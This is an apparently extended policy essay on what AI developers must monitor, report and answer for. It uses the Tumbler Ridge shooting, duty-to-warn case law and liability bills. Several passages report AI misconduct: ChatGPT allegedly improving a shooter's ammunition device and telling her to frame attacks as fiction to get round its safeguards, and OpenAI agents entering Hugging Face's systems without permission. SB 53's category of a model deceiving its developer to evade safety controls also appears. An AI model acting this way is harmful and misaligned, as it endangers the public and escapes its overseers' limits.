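| Summaries of usage | Popular uses that nobody planned, and many accounts behaving alike | Rare uses |
| Published misuse reports | Criminals' methods, which other developers can then look for | How much misuse nobody caught |

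OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described how the first two work together in a February 2026 letter to the Canadian minister for AI, written after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account belonging to the person who later carried out the attack. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but decided not to tell the police.

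The attacker had also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which automated tools flag possible violence. So a developer can identify a user and ban their account without knowing that the same person is using its model through another one.

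Anthropic uses Clio, which it introduced in December 2024, to find patterns in how people use Claude. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, labels each group, and drops groups too small to protect people's identities. Staff might see that many people use Claude to prepare for job interviews, but not who those people are. Anthropic has also used Clio to find a network of accounts that broke its rules by generating spam to manipulate search results, even though no single conversation broke them.

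Clio is well suited to finding popular unintended uses, such as non-programmers' use of Claude Code. It might help less in the dosing case, because if only one firm sends dosing requests, a safeguard that drops small groups of customers could remove the group the developer needs to see.

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on misuse they have stopped. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Such a report gives other developers something specific to search for. It is weak evidence of how common extortion is, since the company chooses which cases to publish and can't include the ones it missed.

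Zero data retention weakens most of these methods. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but once the content is deleted, the developer cannot read the conversation in context, compare it with earlier ones or review it after a complaint. The developer still has billing records, which would show that the clinic-software firm sends 200,000 requests a month but not that they concern drugs. It can also read the firm's website.

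### A billion users and a thousand attackers

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. A very accurate classifier might flag 90% of those 1,000 and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag 900 dangerous users and about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be planning violence.

Human reviewers then look at all the flagged users. Suppose they are also very good, keeping 90% of the true flags and dismissing 99% of the false ones.

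| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | About 1 billion |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | About 1 million |
| Still flagged after human review | 810 | About 10,000 |

After two accurate checks, about one person in 13 on the final list is dangerous, and 190 dangerous people are not on it. The developer can afford the review, which at five minutes per user would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for fewer than 50 people. Deciding what to do with the list is harder, because more than 90% of the people on it are harmless.

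Real results could easily be worse, because the calculation assumes that reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes. Reviewers read the same words as the classifier, so both might take a thriller writer's detailed bombing plan for a real one.

The right response depends on how much it would harm someone who is on the list by mistake. Showing all 10,810 people a crisis line number would do little harm. Banning them would be unfair to about 10,000 people, and sending the police to their homes could harm them much more. Before sending the police, the developer would need further evidence, such as a named target, a date or a record of buying weapons.

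Other kinds of misuse are easier to find because they are more common. If extortionists hold one account in 50,000, as in the earlier example, a billion users include 20,000 of them. The same classifier and reviewers would produce a final list of 16,200 extortionists and about 10,000 innocent users, so more than 60% of the people on it would be extortionists. Extortion may also be easier to recognize, because an extortionist's log may contain stolen files and a ransom note, while someone planning violence may have typed only angry remarks.

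Unintended uses by deployers are even easier to find. Suppose the developer has 20,000 business customers and 200 of them have built dosing features. The classifier would flag 180 of these and about 20 of the others, so nine in ten flags would be correct before anyone reviewed them. The developer can also ask a flagged customer what its product does. An innocent firm would then only have to answer an email, and nobody would need to read any patient's details.

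The risk of error is therefore a strong objection to a duty to identify dangerous individuals among a billion users, but a rather weak objection to a duty to find out what business customers are building. The same is largely true of the objection from privacy. Public debate has understandably concentrated on violent users, but uses like the dosing feature are the ones a developer can most reasonably be expected to find.

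### Removing the incentive not to look

Courts can reduce the incentive not to look by asking what the developer should have known. A developer that could have found a customer's dosing feature by glancing at the customer's website would then gain nothing from not looking. But courts usually judge what a reasonable firm would have known partly by what other firms do, so if no developer checks its customers' websites, each can say that checking is not normal.

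US courts can hold a company responsible for skipping a precaution that most of its industry also skips. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that failed to check what a large customer was selling. But the ruling would come years after the harm, and until then developers would have to guess how much checking was enough.

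A minimum standard set in advance would be clearer. Some of it already exists as voluntary advice. The Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, for example, recommends that even developers of specialised open models consider light monitoring for unintended uses and misuse, by reading public forums and feedback on software repositories. It also recommends being open about how the monitoring works while protecting users' privacy. For a large developer that runs its own model, a reasonable minimum would be to:

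- run classifiers for a short list of severe and recognisable kinds of misuse
- find out what its largest business customers' products do
- give outsiders a way to complain, and have somebody read the complaints
- record what it did about each serious warning

The record of what happened to each warning matters most. Masters had a good monitoring program, but its staff were ignoring it. The DEA could show this only because the company's files were supposed to document each investigation and didn't. Masters would have passed a standard that required only a monitoring system. Smaller developers could do less, but even a team of six can read the complaints it receives.

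The law should also protect developers that look for unintended uses in good faith. Two early cases against online services in the United States show why. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability for a defamatory publication on its service, largely because it hadn't reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York court ruled against Prodigy over a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The rulings gave other companies a reason to stop moderating. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to reverse the Prodigy ruling.

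European platforms had a similar worry. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that EU courts had made a platform's immunity depend on whether its role was "neutral" or "active", and searching for illegal material could look active. Under Article 7 of the DSA, a provider now doesn't lose its immunity "solely because" it investigates diligently and in good faith. Similarly, but more narrowly, the AI code of practice recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

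Article 7 sets about the right limits on this protection. A hosting company doesn't lose its immunity just for searching, but under Article 6 it does if it finds illegal material and leaves it up. Ensuring that nothing a developer found could be used against it would remove the incentive not to look, but also much of the incentive to act. Adam Raine's parents should be able to use OpenAI's flags to argue that it ought to have done more, but not to argue that it is worse than its competitors simply because it had flags.

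No law currently requires the developer in the dosing case to look for the feature, unless a court decides that it should have known. But looking would be easy. Once a quarter, the developer could have an employee visit the websites of its few hundred largest customers and compare what they sell with the usage policy. This would work even under zero data retention, because a firm that sells a dosing feature to clinics has to advertise it somewhere.

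## When to tell regulators or the police

A developer that investigates how its model is used will sometimes find things that an outsider needs to know. If the model changes "weekly" methotrexate to "daily", a regulator can make sure that every clinic using the model hears about the error. If a user is planning to attack a school, a regulator can do little, and the developer has to consider calling the police. Reports about people need different rules from reports about products, because a mistaken report can get a person arrested, whereas a mistake about a product mostly wastes officials' time.

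### Reporting incidents to regulators

The main AI-specific rules come from the EU, California and New York.

| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
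| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including serious security breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
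| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The table shows the maximum time allowed, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

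Article 73 also restricts how a provider investigates. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to fix a dangerous error the same day should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and first tell the authorities what it is changing.

Article 73, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, covers little until the delayed high-risk rules take effect. Even then, medical device law will mostly apply instead in the dosing case. If a patient died, the clinic-software firm would report the death under the device rules, and would use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights.

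The developer of the underlying model has its own duty to report under Article 55 if the model is one of the few with systemic risk. Developers that follow the code of practice have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, 10 days for one or more deaths, and 15 days for most other serious harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It covers four kinds of incident:

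- somebody steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in injury or death
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes injury or death
- a model deceives its developer to get round safety controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something like the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

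New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, but kept a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Most unintended uses fall outside all four of these rules. Nobody has to report the tomato growers, or the dosing feature as long as nobody is hurt. Even the methotrexate error isn't reportable under Article 73 or the code until it harms someone. This is a serious gap, because regulators would much rather learn about a potentially fatal error before anyone dies from it.

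Medical device law handles this better. In the EU, a device maker must report an incident that might have led to a death. In the United States, it must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. If the dosing feature is a medical device, the clinic-software firm probably has to report the methotrexate error even if only one nurse has complained. The developer has no such duty unless it is also responsible for the device. It can still report the error to the FDA voluntarily, and it should if the firm does nothing.

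Ordinary crime is mostly outside the American rules too. The extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations did a great deal of damage, but apparently far less than $1 billion worth. A user who shoots eight people does not meet California's threshold either. None of these rules requires a developer to report a user who has not yet done anything.

### A crime that companies already have to report

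US law does require online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it on their services. They must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law does not require companies to search for the material. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026.

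By comparison, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company alerted the police or similar authorities to a little over 200 cases from July to September, mostly or entirely about possible violence. There are good reasons for this large difference. An abuse image is itself illegal, and software can match it against known images. A message about killing somebody may be a plan, but it may also be a joke, a short story or venting, and typing it is often not a crime. If the law required companies to report every such message, the police would receive more reports than they could handle.

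### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

The company's reviewers had considered a referral at the time. According to O'Leary, they decided that the account showed no "credible and imminent planning".

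About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. The company later said it reserved alerts for imminent risks because broader reporting could cause unintended harm.

OpenAI's threshold is now lower. Under *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. This matters because people who intend violence don't necessarily explain their plans to a chatbot. O'Leary says OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

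She also writes in her letter that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, which probably means before the attack. If so, the company could have applied the new criteria to the violent accounts it had recently banned. Nothing in the letter suggests that it did. A company that decides its old threshold was too high should reopen the most serious cases it closed under that threshold, starting with the recent ones.

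The word "imminent" is still a problem, because a developer that bans a user gives up most of its chance to see what happens next. A therapist who is worried about a patient, but not enough to call anyone, can ask more questions at the next appointment. In this case, OpenAI didn't find the user's second account until after the attack. The ban is often the company's last good opportunity to make a report, so it should decide then whether the person is dangerous, even if no attack seems imminent.

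Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had made one in June 2025, police might have visited the home, found nothing they could act on, and left. But unlike OpenAI, they could have checked for guns and earlier complaints.

### The lawsuits and Canada's bill

Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California, alleging negligence. Some of the suits followed failed mediation. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the province's premier, David Eby, blames 30 new cases on OpenAI's decision to walk away from the talks.

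OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company argues that the witnesses and records are there, and that the cases raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. That argument is reasonable for the shooting itself, but OpenAI made the decision not to call the police, and most of the evidence about that decision is presumably in California.

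On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The release is due on 8 December, and conversations about making weapons will stay sealed for now. Corley ruled only that OpenAI had not given good enough reasons for secrecy, and she has not decided whether the company was negligent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written to the town to say he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police. Neither the ruling nor his apology establishes that OpenAI had a legal duty to do so.

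The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements. It also reported that the chatbot told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If the chat logs confirm this, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's product helped her, not only that its staff failed to report her.

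OpenAI had also cited the US Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of users' messages. Corley found that the company had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it allows disclosure in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, so it would not stop a company from reporting an imminent attack.

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and set up crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, an AI safety advocate quoted there, thinks the bill's effectiveness will depend on details the government has yet to settle. A protocol could mean displaying a helpline number or calling the police.

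The bill also has to respect Canadians' constitutional rights. The Department of Justice Canada's Charter Statement on *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled in October, lists the protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect. This protection restrains the state, not private companies. But if a law makes a company search private conversations and give the results to the police, a defendant can argue that the company was searching on the state's behalf. American courts have dealt with similar arguments about abuse images, which is one good reason for Congress to require companies to report these images but not to search for them.

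### Tarasoff and the duty to protect a stranger

US law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's violence. Someone who overhears a murder plot, for example, has no legal duty to warn the target or call the police. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did, but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar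 killed her that October.

Her parents sued, and the court allowed their claim against the therapists to proceed. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps.

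The court followed the ordinary rule that nobody has to control another person, or warn of the danger that person poses, unless they have what lawyers call a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The therapists had one with Poddar because he was their patient. The campus police had none with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they owed her no duty to warn, even though they knew about the danger and had detained him and let him go.

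California has since limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said that he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day of his release. The same court held that the county did not have to warn anyone, because he had not threatened anyone in particular. Under a later statute, a psychotherapist's duty arises when a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can fulfil it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

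Supporters of a duty can argue that a chatbot company has a special relationship with its users, because people confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists. OpenAI also employs trained reviewers, consults mental health experts on difficult cases and can cut a user off. When its staff assess somebody as possibly violent, they are doing part of what the Berkeley psychologist did.

But a developer's position differs considerably from a therapist's. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient in person and treats perhaps a few dozen people at a time. A developer has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom it knows only by an email address. American courts have also been reluctant to find a special relationship between online services and their users. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a social network owed no duty to a user who had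 bought drugs through it and died. Unlike a social network, a chatbot writes its own replies, so the comparison isn't exact, but a court would have to go further than *Tarasoff* to impose a duty on the chatbot's developer.

Most users probably have no special relationship with a chatbot company. The argument for one is strongest for the few users whose conversations an employee has read and escalated as potentially violent. Even then, the Alameda ruling would be an obstacle if the user never mentioned a particular victim. A plaintiff might reply that the pupils of one small-town school are a far narrower group than all the children in a neighbourhood.

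The plaintiffs may not need to prove a special relationship. The rule in *Tarasoff* concerns people who fail to prevent a danger they did not create. If a company's product makes the danger worse, for example by improving a shooter's equipment, the ordinary duty to take reasonable care may be enough. The Tumbler Ridge logs matter because they could show whether the product did this.

If the cases move to British Columbia, Canadian law will probably matter more. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), which began there, the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal a defendant's plan to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, despite the confidentiality that protects a defendant's communications with his lawyers and their experts. The Court looked for a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. OpenAI's threshold is fairly similar. But the Court was deciding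 when a professional is allowed to disclose such a risk, and the families have to show that OpenAI was required to disclose one.

### The Florida State University cases

People affected by the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are also suing OpenAI. According to Law360, the company has moved to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and, separately, that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

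The first argument depends on what the gunman typed and whether anyone at OpenAI read it before the attack. It would be much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had read the messages and some reportedly expected violence. The second argument is about law and could succeed even if OpenAI knew a good deal, as it did for the campus police in *Tarasoff*.

Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a lawsuit by a woman whose husband died in a shooting that she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Even if she is right that ChatGPT's replies aren't protected speech, she still has to show that OpenAI owed her husband a duty, either because the replies made the attack more likely or because the company should have warned someone.

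A survivor filed another federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). These are all allegations, and no reported ruling in the Florida cases has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to go further. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes his proposed law, which would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes. The law's reach would depend largely on the meaning of "participate". It would address serious failures if the word covered a chatbot that helped someone choose a weapon after he had said what it was for. But if it also covered a chatbot that answered a question about a student union's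 opening hours, almost any developer could be liable for almost any crime.

In September Uthmeier also asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). That remedy seems poorly suited to a failure to warn. A company can hire more reviewers or change its referral criteria while it works on its next model, and stopping that work would do nothing about the people using the current one.

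### Where to set the threshold for calling the police

A low threshold for reporting users to the police will catch more attackers, and Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for one. But it will also send the police to many more innocent people, because people planning violence are so rare that most users flagged by even a very accurate system are harmless.

Police who arrive expecting a killer may frighten or injure someone who is merely ill. According to Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that unannounced officers could distress a young person. Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI and was looking for clients, had no reason to make the company's case. The worry is legitimate, but it should carry less weight when reviewers think the young person may be about to kill somebody.

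A referral can lead to arrest and detention, as a case in Brazil shows. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed this to Brazil's justice ministry, and the police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Nobody has shown that the referral was a false alarm, and it may have saved the boy's life.

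The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If this is true, it is a serious omission, because an answer such as "Yes, tonight" can't be interpreted without the question before it. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, a BBC report (Diniz, 2026), also stressed the importance of analysing the whole context of such conversations. A developer that refers somebody to the police should send both sides of the relevant exchange, and say how confident it is and what it doesn't know.

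Reporting can also discourage people from asking for help. Justice Clark warned in his dissent in *Tarasoff* that patients who could not count on confidentiality would avoid treatment, and that violence might increase as a result. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards tested this by comparing homicide rates across US states that adopted different rules at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by 5%. That is suspiciously large, since therapy patients who make threats can account for only a small share of killings, so something else may have differed between the states. But an increase is plausible. Society should want people who are frightened by their own thoughts to tell a chatbot about them.

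The risk from abusive governments is harder to deal with, because it depends on who receives the report. In some countries the police might use a threat of violence as an excuse to search a dissident's other messages. A woman who says she could kill her violent husband might be in more danger after the police arrive. A developer should decide in advance which authorities it will contact in each country, and limit any report to threats to life. Where it can't trust the police, it may have to ban the user, contact a potential victim or direct people to a local charity instead.

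Governments also ask developers for user data. OpenAI received 146 requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as in the previous six months. In that earlier period, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 such requests, but to only one of ten emergency requests. The company evidently doesn't accept every official claim of an emergency. It should be at least as careful about the referrals it starts itself, since no judge has reviewed them beforehand.

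A sensible threshold would give less weight to imminence and more to how serious and credible the threat is. The company should refer a user to the police if trained reviewers, having read the whole conversation, think there is a realistic chance that the person will kill or seriously injure somebody. Reviewers should normally want at least one concrete sign, such as a chosen target, a weapon the person has or is trying to get, or steps already taken, but they shouldn't require a target, a weapon and a date together. If a user rages about his boss for an hour but mentions nothing practical, the model would try to calm him down and give him a helpline number. The company should refer a user who has bought a gun and asks when the office is busiest, even if he says it's for a novel.

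Developers have less drastic options for the cases in between. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their child's if reviewers see signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. These options are better suited to someone who may harm themselves than to someone planning to kill their family, since the trusted contact might be an intended victim.

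It is hard to judge whether OpenAI has set its threshold well. The company says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it hasn't said how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Anthropic appears to disclose even less. In a blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two police referrals in six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.

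OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to specific figures. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals in each country, how many the police considered well founded, how many led them to someone harmless, and how many attackers the company had reviewed and decided not to report. Companies will be most reluctant to publish the last number, which should be very small.

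## How much a developer must do, and what it can control

Most unintended uses need a much milder response than calling the police. A developer that finds a firm has built a dosing feature on its model can email the firm, fix the model, block the feature or close the firm's account. The right choice depends partly on why the developer has to respond at all to a use that somebody else chose.

### The moral argument for acting

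In the dosing case, the developer supplies the model that produces the wrong doses, knows about these errors, and can reduce them with reasonable effort and without wronging anyone else. If all of that is true, the developer ought to act, but a critic could challenge every part of this argument.

A developer might argue that its contribution makes no difference, because a customer it cuts off can buy another company's model the same afternoon. The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejected this sort of excuse in *Complicity* (2000). So many planes bombed Dresden in 1945 that no single crew made much difference to the destruction, but Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intended to play his part. His argument doesn't apply to most AI developers, since a company that forbids extortion doesn't intend to take part in it.

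Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They think a person can be complicit just by knowingly contributing to somebody else's wrong, however reluctantly. To judge blame, they multiply how bad the wrong is, how much the person contributed, and how responsible the person is for contributing, which depends partly on what they knew. There is little blame if any of these factors is close to zero, and more is added if the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A developer is barely complicit in extortion if it knows only that extortionists hold one account in 50,000, but much more so if it reads a ransom note and leaves the account open.

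Lepora and Goodin also think complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, some of the people who had organised it controlled the refugee camps and took part of the aid. Some aid workers left, while others stayed because leaving would have meant abandoning the refugees. Similarly, a developer that withdraws its model from clinics stops contributing to the wrong doses but abandons patients whom the correct answers were helping.

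Complicity doesn't fit the dosing case well, because there may be no serious wrong to be complicit in. The duty to rescue fits better. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. The passer-by has this duty despite not having caused the danger. The usual objection is that there is always another child to save, so the duty never ends, and a developer with thousands of customers could object similarly.

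US law imposes no general duty to rescue others, but the American Law Institute's Restatement includes an exception for people who create a continuing risk of physical harm, even if they were not at fault. They must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm. A developer is more like someone who created a risk than a passer-by. It therefore has to deal with dangers that its own model creates or worsens, but not with every problem that people mention to a chatbot.

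The developer might next object that, although it knows that about 20 patients a month will get a wrong dose, it doesn't know which 20. Those patients are just as real as ones it could identify, though most people feel more strongly about a child they can see than about a statistic. Knowing the patients' names also wouldn't help the developer fix the error. It would have a much better excuse for waiting if it doubted whether the errors happened at all.

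The workload is a more serious objection. One fix may take little work, but a developer with 20,000 business customers could receive hundreds of complaints a week, many of them wrong. It can reasonably deal with the most dangerous problems first. It also has an advantage over Singer's passer-by, since a single change to a hosted model can protect every patient at once.

The premise about wronging others is the easiest to misjudge. A block takes the tool away from clinics that check every answer, and a suspension could ruin a security tester whose questions happened to look like a thief's. The reasons for letting users depart from the stated purpose still apply once the developer knows what they are doing. The moral argument therefore supports the least burdensome response that will work, which is often something as ordinary as an email.

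### Three views of how far the duty should reach

People who accept some moral duty still disagree about what the law should require. On the narrowest view, a developer is liable for misuse only if it intended or encouraged it. This is roughly the Supreme Court's rule for copyright in *Cox*. The FTC used some of the same reasoning when it dropped the Rytr case. It said that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses, and promised to pursue the people who use them to deceive consumers. It also quoted Ferguson's warning that the original theory risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". But the FTC doesn't hold the narrow view in full, because it still considers suppliers liable if they have reason to know that a customer is deceiving people.

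Under the narrow view, the wrongdoer is to blame, and an honest developer can sell a general tool without studying every buyer. But this view does little for the patient in the dosing case, where nobody encouraged or intended any harm.

The second view follows the ordinary law of negligence, under which a developer should take the care that a reasonable developer would take. Judge Learned Hand gave a rough formula for this in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a wrong dose has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million injury, the expected loss is $10,000, and a developer that could prevent it for $50 should do so.

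*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues from the tugboat ruling that voluntary standards can already matter in negligence cases. A developer that ignored the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks might therefore have to explain why. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), also relies on judge-made law. It would reinforce that law as a way to hold developers accountable and give the country three years to learn before states adopt a patchwork of AI rules.

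The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence liability is too weak for the most dangerous systems. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he points out that a victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and nobody may yet know what would have made the system safe. He favours strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm even if they were careful.

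The third view is that the law should impose a statutory duty of care, strict liability, or both. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a statutory duty to protect children from chatbots. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for those harms and publish the results. The advocacy group doesn't trust voluntary promises, because big AI companies have kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

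Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. The bankruptcy is a good argument for rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, since a right to sue isn't worth much if the company has no money left. But the proposed duty protects only minors, so it wouldn't help an adult who got the wrong dose.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, combines the second and third views. Developers would be liable for careless design or warnings. They would also be strictly liable for a defect that makes a model unreasonably dangerous when someone uses or misuses it in a foreseeable way. The bill would make unreasonable contractual limits on a developer's liability unenforceable.

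In the dosing case, the clinic-software firm would probably be liable as if it were the developer, because it deliberately used the model contrary to its intended use. The actual developer could be liable too, since it has read the log and can hardly call the dosing feature unforeseeable. Under the bill, liability for a failure to warn depends on what the developer knew when the product "left the developer's control". That date is clear for a downloaded model, but a hosted model arguably never leaves the developer's control, so an error the developer discovers in June could count against it in July.

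Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. Hawley has since gone further, summing up his position at a Senate hearing in September 2026 as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The hearing followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, got into the AI company Hugging Face's computers without permission.

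Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. A developer could therefore be liable without knowing a customer's plans. Every leading developer knows that its best models can hack, so liability would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

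Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the same hearing that existing civil law is flexible enough to deal with AI agents, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

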